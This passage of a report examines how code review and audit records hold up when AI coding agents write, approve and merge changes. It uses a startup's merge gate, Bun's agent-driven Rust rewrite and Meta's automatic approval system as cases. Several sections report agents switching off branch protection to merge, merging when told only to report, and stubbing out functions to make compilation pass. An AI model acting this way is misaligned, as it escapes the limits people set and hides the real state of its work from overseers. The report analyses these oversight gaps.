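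Woodruff worries that a firm can speed up review in two ways that look the same on a dashboard. It can make changes easier to understand, with smaller diffs and better tests, or it can let more of them through without anyone understanding them. The second way did reduce merge times at the company with the mandate. He and colleagues advise firms that set a target for output to set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well, and to decide in advance which pull requests may go in without a human reviewer, as Meta has done for low-risk changes. They also advise firms to track which code people no longer review. A firm can find much of this in its existing GitHub records, which is where He and colleagues found it.

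## What recorded approvals showed at a fintech startup

At Bashi AI, the London startup that Manji describes, agents worked through people's accounts, so an approval under someone's name did not show that the person had made the decision. The company is building a platform that reads a borrower's confidential financial documents and drafts a credit memo for analysts. While preparing for its SOC 2 audit, it had to explain how every change reached the product.

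Manji, the company's technical lead, directed many of the agents, manages the two engineers who took part, and wrote the paper with help from Claude, the AI model behind the agents. The records are private, so outsiders can't check his counts. Most of the findings are unflattering to his own team, which is some reason to trust them.

### Three people and many agent sessions

The engineering team is Manji and the two engineers, who review pull requests and also write code with agents. All the agents were sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent. A session is one run, and Claude Code saves a transcript of it.

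Manji ran many sessions at once and gave them different jobs. An orchestrator session briefed the others and ran the merges, while a project-management session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and relayed approvals. Other sessions wrote the code.

No session had its own GitHub account. Manji's sessions used his login, which he calls the lead account, and the engineers' sessions used theirs. GitHub does not count a person's approval of work they asked Copilot to do, but that rule could not help because GitHub could not distinguish a session's actions from those of the person whose login it used. The lead account could also open, approve and merge pull requests and change the rules that protected the main code.

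### The merge gate before and after

The team merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Until 27 September, administrators could merge without anyone else's approval, and usually did. From 28 September, the team's rule was that a change could enter the main code or a release only after another account had approved it and the required tests had passed.

| | Before the gate | After the gate |
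|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 442 | 344 |
| Merges per week | 45 | 129 |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer requested changes | 12 (2.7%) | 18 (5.2%) |
| Merges with another account's prior approval, leaving out a bot's package updates | 127 of 391 (32%) | 314 of 332 (95%) |

The share of merged pull requests with changes requested nearly doubled after the gate, but reviewers may not have become stricter. The gate may simply have put more changes in front of them, since two thirds of the earlier merges had no prior approval from a second account. If all 12 of the earlier requests for changes were on the 127 pull requests that did have one, reviewers objected to about 9% of what they reviewed before the gate and under 6% afterwards. The counts are also small enough that the difference could be due to chance. They leave out any change that a reviewer stopped for good, because the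 study covers only merged pull requests.

Manji checked whether the gate had worked without relying on GitHub's enforcement. For each merge, he checked whether another account had approved the exact revision merged and whether the tests had passed on that revision beforehand. During the first five days of the new rule, agent sessions and their scripts switched enforcement off around individual merges, mostly as part of an emergency security repair, and 18 of 59 merges failed his check. From 3 October enforcement stayed on, and all 263 merges into the main code passed, again excluding the bot's.

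The sessions could switch off the approval rule because they had the lead account's powers. On 25 September, one session extended the rule to administrators. About an hour later another session removed it, and that session and its helpers merged nine pull requests before restoring it. Written instructions did not reliably limit the sessions either. In August, a session told to research and report merged two pull requests on its own.

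### Matching approvals to sessions

To find out who or what had submitted each approval, Manji searched about 2,200 transcript files for commands that approve or merge a pull request. He then matched each command to the GitHub event that followed it, allowing ten minutes for a direct command and four hours for a script that waits for tests. In a random sample he checked by hand, all 15 approval matches and 14 of 15 merge matches were correct.

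After the gate took effect, the lead account approved 86 pull requests other than the bot's. An agent session submitted each approval, usually through a script that checked that the tests had passed on the current revision and then approved the pull request. Sessions or their scripts also made nearly all of the lead account's merges.

A matched command shows that a session submitted the approval, but not who decided to give it. Manji had made some of the decisions himself and told a session to relay them, and had left others to sessions assigned to look for faults. Neither he nor GitHub recorded which were which.

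The method also covers only Manji's own computer. Of the 360 approvals that still stood after the gate was introduced, 259 came from the engineers' accounts. He had no transcripts from their machines, so his count of approvals submitted by agents is a minimum.

### How the record satisfies separation of duties

Separation of duties is the principle that nobody should have enough power to misuse a system alone. The glossary entry *Separation of Duty (SOD)* from NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a paycheck, which the same person should not both prepare and authorize. In code review, the principle means that someone other than the author must approve a change. This protects against fraud and sabotage as well as mistakes, since a dishonest author would need an accomplice.

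Software can check that two accounts differ more easily than it can check that two people took part. The NIST entry defines the two-person rule in terms of "users", and the second user can be anyone with permission except the first. Level 4 of SLSA's *Source*, a set of security requirements for managing code, is worded more strictly and requires two trusted persons to review every change to a protected branch. Manji notes that SOC 2 does not prescribe a two-person review.

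Suppose an engineer at the startup asks an agent to correct how the platform adds up a borrower's debts. The agent writes the code and opens a pull request from the engineer's account. The tests pass. Manji's project-management session reviews the diff, finds nothing wrong and approves it through the lead account, and the orchestrator merges the change. GitHub shows a change by an engineer and an approval from the technical lead. This record satisfies the rule, although it is possible that neither person read any of the code.

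For 71 of the 263 merges after 3 October (27%), the only valid approval was one that a session had submitted through the lead account. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried markers of agent authorship. Manji says only that the records can't establish who decided in these cases, not that no person was involved.

The control still offers some protection, because an engineer who wanted to slip in malicious code would have to get it past a session that someone else ran. The study did not measure how well that session caught honest mistakes. The control is weakest against the lead account, which could suspend the rule, as could any session using that account. Manji points out that an account with such power would be a weakness even without agents, but that agents made the power quick and routine to use.

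### What an auditor can infer

An auditor with only GitHub's log could establish a good deal about the order of events, but much less about the people behind them.

| Auditor's question | What the log shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the change? | The account and the time | Whether a person or an agent decided |
| Was the approved version the one merged? | The revision approved and the revision merged | How closely anyone read the combined change, if it came from a stack |
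| Did the tests pass first? | The result and time of each run | What the tests covered on that date |
| Did anything bypass the rule? | The current settings | Earlier settings, and merges into unprotected branches |
| Who merged it? | The account and the time | Whether a script or agent did it, and on whose instruction |

Manji expects an auditor to sample the changes that reached customers, which by 16 October included 43 of the 71, and to take their approvals as Manji's own. No auditor has yet tested this. Manji proposes that the company disclose the practice and back each approval with a record that someone with authority took responsibility for the decision. Without that disclosure, even an accurate log would mislead the auditor.

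### Reviews that agents drafted

An engineer's account had approved the other 192 merges. But one of the two engineers told Manji that review agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then read the findings and the exact text of the review before posting it, and decided whether to block the change.

Written comments are weaker evidence of human review when agents draft them. On 14 October, one engineer's account approved a stack of eight pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. He et al. would count all eight as substantive reviews if a person had written the text. The record would be the same whether the engineer had studied the code beforehand or checked only what the agents reported.

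The orchestrator then merged the seven upper pull requests into the bottom one in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the pull request below it, so six of the seven were merged with approvals that no longer matched their contents. The gate did not cover those working branches, but it did cover the last step, where GitHub cancelled the old approval and the engineer had to approve the combined 1,325 lines again.

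The same engineer who described the review agents also gave examples of review changing the outcome. In one agent-built pull request, a flaky test, meaning one that can pass or fail on the same code, had passed in the automated checks but failed in three of five runs on the engineer's own machine. If it failed at the same rate in the automated checks, it would still pass a single run 40% of the time, and the gate required only one pass. Running the test several times exposed a problem that reading the diff might never have revealed. The engineer called the passing result "green by luck", and the team fixed the test before merging.

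### An approval with a condition

On 16 October, the engineer approved two other agent-built pull requests on the condition that a figure that would otherwise pass as valid was fixed. The team was tracking that fix in a separate issue. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded both as ordinary approvals. The lead account merged both pull requests without the fix. The engineer later opened a new pull request to make the correction for one of them.

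These merges came just after the study's cutoff, so they are not among the 786. The engineer noticed a problem and meant that the change should wait, but wrote this in the text of an approval. A condition written there works only if whoever merges the change reads it, and the team's merge script checked only the approval, the tests and the revision. If the engineer had requested changes instead, GitHub would have blocked the merge, and Manji now advises putting conditions in a request for changes.

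### Checking only what the agent found

A person who checks an agent reviewer's findings can easily remove its false alarms, but will find it harder to catch the defects it missed. Suppose a change contains ten defects, and the agent reports four of them along with two false alarms. A careful engineer confirms the four, dismisses the two and posts an accurate review. The defect yield is still 40% unless the engineer also looks somewhere the agent did not. Manji raises this problem but has no data on how often it happened.

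In Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, five AI models wrote code for ten situations that commonly cause failures in live systems, then reviewed their own work, over 3,000 trials. The models caught the critical failure 13% of the time, but when asked directly what could break, they named it every time.

In one example, the code retried after an outside service failed, but every client waited the same length of time, so they could all retry at once and overload the service. The models' responses described the logic as sound until the author asked about 1,000 clients. This is one person's blog, and the author chose the failures, so 13% is not a general rate. But the result fits the accounts of both of Manji's engineers, who told him that review mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values. One of them added that reading the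 diff alone, "like a model would", achieved little.

Agents that review their own work are already common. In the 2026 LeadDev survey that Kerner describes, 47% of respondents said their organizations relied on AI coding agents to review code those agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if customers worry about agents checking their own work.

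In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it, so at least some of the 47% have not left review to agents. And 74% said a person always or usually verified what an AI review tool flagged. This is sensible, but it has the limit Manji describes because it covers only what the tool flagged.

Outside companies with audits to pass, often only one person handles an agent's code. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports on a study of 25,264 agent pull requests in popular GitHub projects. In 78.9% of them, a single developer both reviewed and edited the agent's code. Projects merged about 81% of the pull requests handled by one person and 80% of those handled by several, but the study did not follow the code after the merge.

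### Recording who decided

Some companies let AI approve changes openly. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes a system in which over 19% of the company's pull requests are merged without a human reviewer. Intercom labels and logs each AI approval, and it consulted its auditors about the evidence before expanding the system. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't settle whether the reviews are good enough. But Intercom's auditors can find every change that AI approved, while an auditor of Manji's startup could not do so from GitHub's records.

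Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Anthropic also logs the reasons for automated approvals and has people check a sample, weighted toward riskier changes. He recommends giving each agent its own identity with the fewest permissions it needs. He learned this after an agent that could not deploy code asked another agent that could write code to push a fix. Human review caught the attempt.

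Separate identities would not be enough at Manji's startup, because on GitHub an account with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews. He therefore proposes counting only approvals from code owners, all of whom would be people, and letting only people change the gate's settings. Agents could still review and comment.

GitHub similarly lets administrators limit Copilot's approvals to certain files. A team could, for example, let Copilot approve changes to documentation and have people approve changes to billing code.

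The proposal works only if the person approves through an account that no agent can use. Even then, the person could approve whatever an agent recommended without understanding it, which is the problem comprehension audits address. The startup had not yet made these changes when Manji finished the paper, three days after the cutoff, and agents were still acting through the lead account.

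## The million-line rewrite of Bun

On 14 May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, merged a pull request that added about a million lines of agent-written code. He has explained at length how he decided to merge it, and he does not claim to have read all the code. At Manji's startup, by contrast, the records could not show whether a person had decided to merge a change.

Bun is a JavaScript runtime, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. It also includes a package manager, a test runner and other tools, and gets over 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it. The pull request moved Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) is the fullest account. Sumner works for Anthropic and used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5, so Anthropic benefits if the account impresses people.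 Outsiders can check the public code and tests, but not how carefully he read them.

### Sixty-three weeks of reading

A Zig programmer has to release each piece of memory explicitly. Bun's developers sometimes forgot, or released the same piece twice, which caused leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner estimated that a rewrite by hand would take three engineers about a year, with no bug fixes or new features in the meantime, and says the team would never have done it. Instead he ran about 50 agent workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 Claude sessions working at once. At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000.

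*How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust* (michaellady, 2026) reports that GitHub counted 1,009,257 added lines in 2,188 files. At 400 lines an hour, reading them would take about 2,500 hours, or 63 forty-hour weeks. Someone reading day and night for all 11 days would have needed to read more than 3,800 lines an hour to finish.

The diff would not have helped much either. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that the pull request deleted only a few thousand lines. The Zig code stayed in the repository for later removal, according to OpenNET's *Утверждён перевод JavaScript-платформы Bun на язык Rust*. GitHub therefore displayed the Rust files as new code, with no old version beside them. To compare the Rust with the Zig, a reader would have had to open the 535,496 lines of Zig separately.

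### Translation rules and a trial run

Sumner asked for a mechanical translation that kept the same architecture and followed the Zig code closely, leaving cleaner Rust for later. A human or agent could then check each Rust file against the Zig file it came from.

Before the agents wrote any code, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide called PORTING.md, which The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes as 600 lines long. One rule banned Rust's standard code for files and networks, because Bun handles those itself. Another required agents to leave a note wherever they had to rearrange the logic, so that people comparing the two versions would not be confused.

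Rust also requires information about how long each piece of memory stays valid, which the Zig code did not specify. A second workflow traced every field of every data structure and proposed an answer, two more agents challenged each proposal, and the results went into a table called LIFETIMES.tsv. In another round of review, agents looked for contradictions between the two documents, and then Sumner read both himself.

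The 600-line guide was probably the best use of his reading time. At 400 lines an hour, it takes an hour and a half to read, and one bad rule in it could have produced the same mistake in hundreds of files.

He then tried the method on three of the 1,448 Zig files. One agent translated each file, two checked that it behaved like the original and followed the documents, and a fourth applied their corrections. A trial this small takes little work and can expose a bad rule or a flawed workflow, but it is unlikely to include the rare patterns that cause trouble later.

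### Agents reviewing agents

The workflows used the same arrangement for the rest of the code, with two reviewing agents for each writing agent. Each reviewer worked in a separate session, saw the diff but not the author's reasoning, and was told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner justifies the separation by arguing that authors, human or AI, are biased toward getting their own code accepted.

In one case, Bun passed a data pipe to an outside library that would close it a moment later. Because Rust automatically releases memory at the end of a block of code, Bun would have released the pipe's memory while the library was still using it, and the library would then have released it again. The code compiled and looked reasonable, but a reviewing agent spotted the problem.

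Sumner shows three such catches and mentions many others, which is good evidence that the agents did more than approve each other's work. But nobody measured what share of the defects the reviewers caught. The agents that wrote and reviewed the code were also all Claude, so if the model misunderstood some difference between Zig and Rust, they could all miss the mistake.

### Correcting the process

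When something went wrong, Sumner usually had Claude change the instructions that had produced the code, rather than correcting the code by hand. The agents then redid the work.

About two minutes into the full run, agents sharing one copy of the code started using Git commands that set aside or discarded each other's unfinished edits. Sumner had Claude add a rule against any Git command that did more than commit a specific file.

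A more worrying problem came up when Sumner asked the agents to get the whole program to compile. The first full check had found about 16,000 errors. Some agents removed errors by replacing the functions that contained them with empty stand-ins, and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it. He says the behavior stopped within a few hours.

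Correcting the process is efficient when the same mistake appears in many files, because one edit prevents later copies. But Sumner had noticed the workarounds through their long comments, so his rule against long comments risked hiding them. An agent could follow the rule by shortening or omitting the comment while keeping the workaround, and reviewers could then find it only by checking the code itself or running it.

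### Tests that did not depend on the language

Bun's test suite was the most important check on the rewrite. It was written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig program and the Rust one. Two days after the first run on the project's test servers, the agents had cut the number of failing test files from 972 to 23. They kept fixing failures until the whole suite passed on six platforms.

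On Linux, the final suite had 60,624 tests in 4,174 files and made 1,386,826 individual checks. The number of tests is a better guide than the number of checks to how much of Bun's behavior the suite covers, because a single line inside a loop can account for thousands of checks, and 60,000 tests is still a lot.

### What Sumner examined himself

Sumner describes his own part in some detail. He

- read the translation guide and the table of memory lifetimes;
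- spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows and reading their output for problems;
- checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the Zig and the Rust;
- read "a lot of" the code himself, with the two versions side by side;
- confirmed that the tests were really running and that none were being skipped;
- tried a number of commands on his own machine before merging.

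He was in a much better position to judge than most people who approve agents' work, because he had written the first version of Bun and had the authority to throw the translation away. Techzine reports that on 5 May he was still suggesting that the Rust code might never become part of Bun.

Sumner's review is weakest on independence. He had directed the agents for 11 days, so he was not a second reader in the usual sense. He also doesn't say how much code he read. If he spent 40 hours reading 400 lines an hour, he covered 16,000 lines, or 1.6% of the total. That sample might help him judge whether the agent reviewers were doing their job, but it could not count as an inspection of the code.

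### Whether the tests were strong enough

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, published the best-known criticism the day after Sumner's account. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he calls the new code a million lines of "unreviewed slop" and asks why anyone should trust the tests. Sumner had justified the rewrite with a long list of bugs in the Zig version, and Kelley argues that if the test suite missed those bugs, it could miss new ones too.

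Kelley is not a neutral observer. Bun had stopped donating $60,000 a year to the foundation behind Zig, and he had long disapproved of how Bun's team worked. But he admits that he had doubted the technology could manage such a rewrite, and that Sumner succeeded.

His argument is partly right. The tests only had to find differences between the two versions, which is easier than finding every old bug, and a translation that reproduces an old leak makes nothing worse. But the tests can only find differences in behavior that they exercise. The old bugs survived because they occurred in rare circumstances, such as a connection closing halfway through an operation, and the tests would also miss new bugs there. Rust's compiler catches some of those. Calling the code "unreviewed" is accurate if it means that no person read most of it, but unfair if it means that nothing checked it.

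Kelley also disputes Sumner's statement that the team had been fuzzing the Zig version around the clock. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail, and it finds rare errors that ordinary tests miss. According to Kelley, Bun's developers had told him on calls that they were not fuzzing anything. Whether the team fuzzed the Zig version affects how well anyone knew its faults, but not whether the new version matched it.

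Techzine reported that other critics said the team had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner denied weakening any. He said the merge changed 28 test files, adding 1,312 lines and removing 141, and that nobody had deleted a test file, skipped an existing test or removed its checks. The merge did add five temporarily disabled tests for known bugs in the translation that the team had not yet fixed.

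At least one test change did help the Rust version pass, but it was harmless. The test gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error message instead of a crash. The Rust version used less memory per level and read the file successfully, so the test failed. Sumner's team raised the number to 200,000, so the test still checks whether Bun fails gracefully.

The test changes needed a human reader more than any other part of the pull request, because everything else depended on them. At 400 lines an hour, an independent reviewer could have read all 1,453 changed lines in under four hours.

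### Nineteen regressions

By 8 July the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one. That is few for a million lines, but most users were still on the last Zig release, so the count came from only some of Bun's users.

Sumner says that most of them came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, an assertion (a statement that something must be true) runs in every build. The Rust compiler removes the form of assertion that the agents chose from the finished product, along with any code inside it. One of these assertions contained a call that the program needed, so hot reloading, which updates a page as someone edits its code, broke for some projects, although the builds that Bun's developers used themselves worked normally.

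Comparing the two versions side by side is a poor way to find this kind of mistake because the lines match. The reviewing agents had been told to check that the Rust followed the Zig, and here it did. A person who knew Rust well and read the line on its own might have been more suspicious.

Another regression was visible in the code. Bun keeps a list of long file names, and an agent had set the size of each block in the list to 64 as a temporary value, whereas the Zig code used at least 2,048. This lowered the limit from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The number was marked as a stand-in in a comment beside it, so anyone who read that line would probably have asked about it. Correcting the process was unlikely to catch the problem because it was one mistake in one file.

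The same fault exposed an old error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. When the list filled up, the program tried to write just past the end of a block. Rust stopped the program, whereas the Zig build that Bun shipped on macOS and Linux would have overwritten other memory.

### Unsafe code

Rust lets programmers turn off some of the compiler's protection inside blocks marked "unsafe". Bun needs these blocks to call C and C++ libraries. In July, Sumner counted about 13,000 uses of the keyword, covering roughly 27,000 of 780,000 lines. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, the developer Tero Piirainen takes the number of unsafe blocks as a sign that the rewrite did not deliver the memory safety that had justified it.

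That goes too far, because the Zig compiler gave the code none of this protection. The Rust compiler now checks most of the program for mistakes that reviewers used to have to find. For example, Sumner says the team once tried to fix a large memory leak in the Zig version but did not merge the fix, partly because it was hard to be confident that the cleanup was right. The team fixed the leak in the Rust version.

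The marking also shows a human reviewer where to look. Reading all the unsafe lines at 400 lines an hour would take about 67 hours, or less than two working weeks. Reviewing them would take longer, because whether an unsafe line is correct often depends on the code that calls it.

However, the marking helps only if it is accurate. Within two days of the merge, *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) reported a GitHub issue about a function that looked safe but discarded information about how long a piece of text would remain valid. Code with no unsafe blocks could use the function to access memory that no longer held the text. The project also failed checks by Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and looks for such violations. The proposed fix marked the function as unsafe, which warns callers but leaves them responsible for using it safely.

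A changelog for the week of the merge, *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), lists 36 security problems the team patched. Some may have been old faults that the translation preserved. The team later went through 11 rounds of AI security review and began running Miri on a growing part of the code.

### From merge to release

Sumner answers those who thought he had merged too early by distinguishing merging from releasing. On 14 May he was confident enough to commit the project to Rust, but not to release the Rust version to everyone. Much of the checking therefore happened after the merge, while the old version was still available to users.

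Anthropic's customers got the new version early, though, because Claude Code has used it since 17 June. Startup on Linux became about 10% faster, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed any other change. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed part of this independently in July, when he searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the unreleased version number and the names of 563 Rust files. Use on millions of machines is a demanding test, but Claude Code is one application and probably uses only some of Bun's features.

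The public release took much longer than the rewrite. According to announcements collected by Piirainen, Sumner promised on 24 June to release version 1.4 on 7 July. He then gave several more dates, and on 17 August he was still promising it for "tomorrow". It came out on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Some of the delay must have come from other work, because the release also contained many new features.

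The number of pull requests waiting for a decision grew rapidly. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Tom Lockwood, 2026) counted 1,277 open pull requests from robobun, the project's agent account, on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. By mid-August, Piirainen found more than 5,000 open pull requests in all. Robobun had made about 15,800 commits in a month, compared with Sumner's 790. Many of the open requests may be duplicates or abandoned attempts, so their number is not a count of bugs. But they suggest that the agents were proposing changes much faster than the team could decide on them.

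Lockwood also points out that the $165,000 leaves out the test servers and everything the team and its agents did after the merge. He guesses that the true cost was close to $800,000, but this assumes spending of $10,000 a day, a figure he made up for illustration.

In its release notes, Bun (2026) reports more than 2,900 fixed issues and 1,517 additional passing tests from Node.js, the older and more widely used JavaScript runtime. Claude Code's typical processor use in production fell from 5.8% to 2.5%. The notes cover everything since version 1.3.0, including work done in Zig, and the team attributes the lower processor use to changes in memory management, not to Rust. We can therefore learn little about the translation from these figures, but they make it hard to argue that the rewrite left Bun unusable or impossible to develop further.

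By 10 October Bun had reached version 1.4.3, which fixed another 166 issues (Sumner, 2026, *Bun v1.4.3*). Some of those probably came from the rewrite and others from new features or older code. A better measure would be the number of bugs found since the August release that occur in the Rust version but not in the last Zig one.

### Which parts need an older program

The entrepreneur Paul Dix, whom Willison quotes, thinks people underrate the rewrite when they call it easy because the agents had an existing program to copy. In his view, anyone who can build a way to verify the results and give good direction can get complex, reliable software from AI. But at Bun, most of the verification already existed. The table compares what the Zig version supplied with what a team would have for a new feature.

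| Part of the method | What the Zig version supplied | What a team has for new code |
|---|---|---|
| Translation rules | Finished code to translate | A design that people still have to agree on |
| Agent reviewers | The right behavior for each file | A written specification, if it is detailed enough |
| Tests | A suite that the old program already passed | New tests, perhaps by the agent that wrote the code |
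| Trial run and process fixes | 1,448 similar tasks | Few repeated tasks, in most features |
| Human judgment | An engineer who knew the program well | An engineer who has never seen the code |

Separating authors from reviewers is the easiest practice to apply elsewhere, since an agent can look for bugs in a diff without an original to compare it with. A trial run also works for other repetitive jobs, such as replacing an outdated library across a thousand files. The test suite is much harder to replace. The Pragmatic Engineer lists an extremely robust suite among the conditions for repeating the method, along with a motivated engineer who knows the code and a large budget.

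Other successful ports have also relied on something to compare the new code against. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), an agent's translation of a text-search component passed 122 of 168 tests at first and all of them after several more attempts. A separate agent then reran the tests to verify the first agent's report and checked for cheating. The type checker added in Bun 1.4.3 is a port of an existing one and passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests.

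The older program can belong to another team. Bun's developers used Node.js's tests to check whether their version of a Node.js feature behaved correctly. But version 1.4 also introduced Bun.WebView, a tool for controlling a web browser from a program. No earlier version of Bun had it, so somebody had to decide what it should do, and the tests can only be as good as that decision.

Most of the work that agents hand to reviewers also has no older program to check it against. For example, when a hotel guest moves a booking to a more expensive night, the agent may have to guess who pays the difference. If it guesses wrong and writes tests based on that guess, every test will still pass.

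## Meta's automatic approval of low-risk changes

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, lets software approve and merge the code changes that seem least likely to cause trouble, which leaves reviewers more time for the rest. This method doesn't need an older program to check new code against.

Automatic approval reversed Meta's earlier policy. Meta (2022) wrote on its engineering blog that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception". (At Meta a diff is a change set, and landing a diff means merging it.) By 2026 there was far more code to review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the average diff landed by a person had grown by 105.9% in a year. The number of diffs per developer had grown by 51%, and they attribute more than 80% of that growth to AI agents. If both figures cover the same diffs, each developer's output in lines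 had roughly tripled in a year. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting for review.

Meta uses RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) to decide which diffs can land without a human reviewer. A diff must pass a series of checks, and if it fails any of them, a person reviews it as before.

### Sorting changes by author and source

RADAR first separates diffs written by people from diffs written by programs. It then sorts the programs' diffs by source:

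- A deterministic codemod makes the same mechanical edit wherever it applies, such as moving calls from an old interface to a new one. People approve the codemod once, and its diffs then skip both the risk score and the AI review.
- An AI-generated codemod uses a language model to write each edit. The results vary, so RADAR checks every diff.
- A RACER runbook is a set of standing instructions for a recurring job, such as deleting unused code, which Meta's coding agent RACER carries out. At the time of the study RACER was landing about 3,000 diffs a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

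RADAR accepts a runbook only if, over the previous 60 days, enough of its diffs landed to judge its record, people reverted or rejected few of them, and none caused a production incident (a failure in the live service). It can therefore block one runbook and accept another that makes identical edits.

Each runbook has a daily cap, from 10 diffs for a new runbook to 2,000 for one with an established record. This limits how far a mistake can spread, but at the highest cap, 2,000 copies of a subtle mistake could land before anyone noticed the first. Meta also permanently blocks runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. It excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", to stop agents changing the tests without human oversight, but a runbook that edits tests would pass this filter if its name contained none of those words.

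For a human-written diff to qualify, its author must have an engineering or data role, or have committed more than ten diffs in the past year. The author must also belong to an on-call rotation, a group that takes turns dealing with failures. Interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days. Drafts, previously rejected diffs and diffs that touch certain files do not qualify.

Regardless of who wrote the diff, RADAR does not land changes to open-source code, code that falls under SOX (the US Sarbanes-Oxley law on financial reporting), or code for which Meta requires additional reviews.

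### The risk score

The next check is the Diff Risk Score, which predicts how likely a diff is to cause a production incident. Meta trained the model behind the score on past diffs, some of which had caused incidents. Meta (2025) describes a version built on its Llama language model and credits it with ending the company's major code freezes, periods when developers could not ship changes.

RADAR's thresholds are percentiles. At P5, only the 5% of diffs with the lowest risk qualify, and at P50, the half with the lowest risk do.

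| Source of the diff | Default or typical threshold | AI review of each diff | Record or approval required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | P5 | Yes | Eligible author |
| AI-generated codemod | P20 | Yes | Vetted configuration |
| Ordinary RACER runbook | P20 | Yes | 60-day record |
| Allowlisted RACER runbook | P50 | Yes | 60-day record and an established safety history |
| Deterministic codemod | None | No | One approval of the codemod |

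It makes sense that people face the strictest threshold, because their past diffs are a weaker guide to their next one. A runbook does one narrow job repeatedly, while an engineer may fix a spelling mistake one day and rewrite the login system the next.

Each organization within Meta can set its own thresholds. One, which Adams and colleagues call OrgA, relaxed the threshold for automated diffs so far that the score has almost no effect, and it relies on the AI reviewer instead. But elsewhere the paper lists OrgA's thresholds for automated diffs as P20 and P50, so it is unclear how strict the system is at OrgA.

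A percentile threshold also has a weakness if agents make the average diff riskier. If Meta then recalculates the percentiles, the safest half will be riskier than before, but the same share of diffs will still pass.

### What the score leaves behind

Adams and colleagues illustrate the score with a model that flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 100 out of 10,000 diffs would cause an incident, the model flags 1,000 diffs, including 60 of those 100. The other 40 are among the 9,000 diffs it did not flag.

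The score is still useful, because 6% of the diffs in the flagged tenth would cause an incident, about 13 times the 0.44% rate among the rest. But a team that stopped reading the unflagged diffs would have no chance of catching those 40 in review.

The 60% is an example, and Meta's earlier measurements were lower. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on past diffs to see how many incidents each would have caught. The table applies the paper's results to the same 10,000 diffs.

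| Model | Incidents caught by flagging 1,000 diffs | Incidents left in the other 9,000 | Incidents left in the safest 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 60 | 40 | Not given |
| Regression model in use in 2024 | 28 | 72 | 15 |
| Best language model in the 2024 tests | 42 | 58 | 11 |

The last column matters most for RADAR because even P50, its loosest standard threshold, requires a diff to be in the safer half. On the 2024 figures, that half would contain between 11 and 15 of the 100 incidents. The score may have improved since then, but the remaining checks have to catch any harmful diffs it lets through.

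Amazon's Prime Video has a similar model for deciding which changes may go out during live events, when it normally freezes all changes. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports a precision of 0.926 (the share of flagged changes that were risky) and a recall of 0.788 (the share of risky changes that the model flagged). About 5% of Prime Video's changes have caused incidents. If the test data had the same proportion, 1,000 changes would include 50 risky ones, and the model would flag about 39 and miss 11. Prime Video had not yet tried the model during a live event.

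### The AI reviewer and the last checks

The risk score is a single number that doesn't identify what a diff does, so RADAR has a language model read the code and sort each change into categories. The safe ones include deleting unused code, restructuring without a change in behavior, and adding tests, logging or comments. The warning signs include logic errors, security holes, slower performance and large structural changes. RADAR accepts the diff only if every change falls into a safe category and the model rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. If the model finds any warning sign, RADAR sends the diff to a person.

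A rating of 8 does not mean that the model is right 80% of the time, and Adams and colleagues do not report how often its approvals at 8, 9 or 10 are wrong. A team could measure this by having people review a random sample of approvals at each rating.

There is better evidence that the design of an AI reviewer affects how much it gets wrong. When engineers at the internet company Cloudflare simply gave a language model a diff and asked it to find bugs, it made vague suggestions and reported syntax errors that did not exist, according to the company's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). They replaced this setup with up to seven specialized reviewers, for subjects such as security and performance, and a coordinator that removes duplicates and judges how serious each finding is. Cloudflare says the new system flags real bugs accurately and approves clean code.

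Cloudflare's first reviewer mostly erred by raising false alarms. In RADAR, a false alarm only sends a harmless diff to a person, as would have happened without automatic approval. A wrong approval does more damage because it can put a faulty diff into the main code before anyone has read it. An AI reviewer's false alarm rate is therefore weak evidence of whether it can safely approve changes.

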